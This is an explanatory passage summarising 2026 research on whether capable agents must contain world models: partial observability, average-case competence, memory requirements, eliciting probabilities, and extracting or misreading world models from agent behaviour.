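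Several other papers from 2026 weaken the assumptions about competence. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly or cannot see everything, and shows that goals combining only two alternatives are enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires agents to do well only on average. Suppose an agent faces bets in which one side wins 75% of the time and the other 25%. Choosing the worse side lowers its chance of winning by two thirds, so an agent whose average success rate is 2% below the best achievable rate chooses the worse side only 3% of the time.

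Nayebi also shows what an agent must remember when it cannot see everything. Suppose two mornings look alike, but high demand is likely on one because of last night's frost, while low demand is likely on the other. A baker who has forgotten the frost has to bet the same way on both mornings, so she chooses the worse side on one. She therefore has to remember the frost to be competent.

However, simple bets reveal little about how strongly the baker expects an outcome. If she always bets on the more likely one, she makes the same bet whether she gives it a 60% or a 90% chance. Nayebi proves that such bets cannot in general identify her probabilities. Offering her choices between betting on the outcome and entering lotteries with known odds can reveal them. Even then, as Nayebi notes, an agent need not make distinctions that its goals don't require.

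An agent may nevertheless learn more than its training seems to require. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) extract a model of the environment from an agent's estimates of how much reward each action will bring for each of many goals. One agent had learned to move a simulated arm to given positions, with no training on velocity. The researchers trained a new controller entirely inside the model extracted from this agent, and the controller was nearly optimal at reaching target velocities.

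*World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives a reason for caution about extracting a world model from an agent's behaviour. If an agent is not competent at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be competent. An observer who sees only the behaviour may then mistake the false model for the true one, so the observer needs to verify the agent's competence independently.
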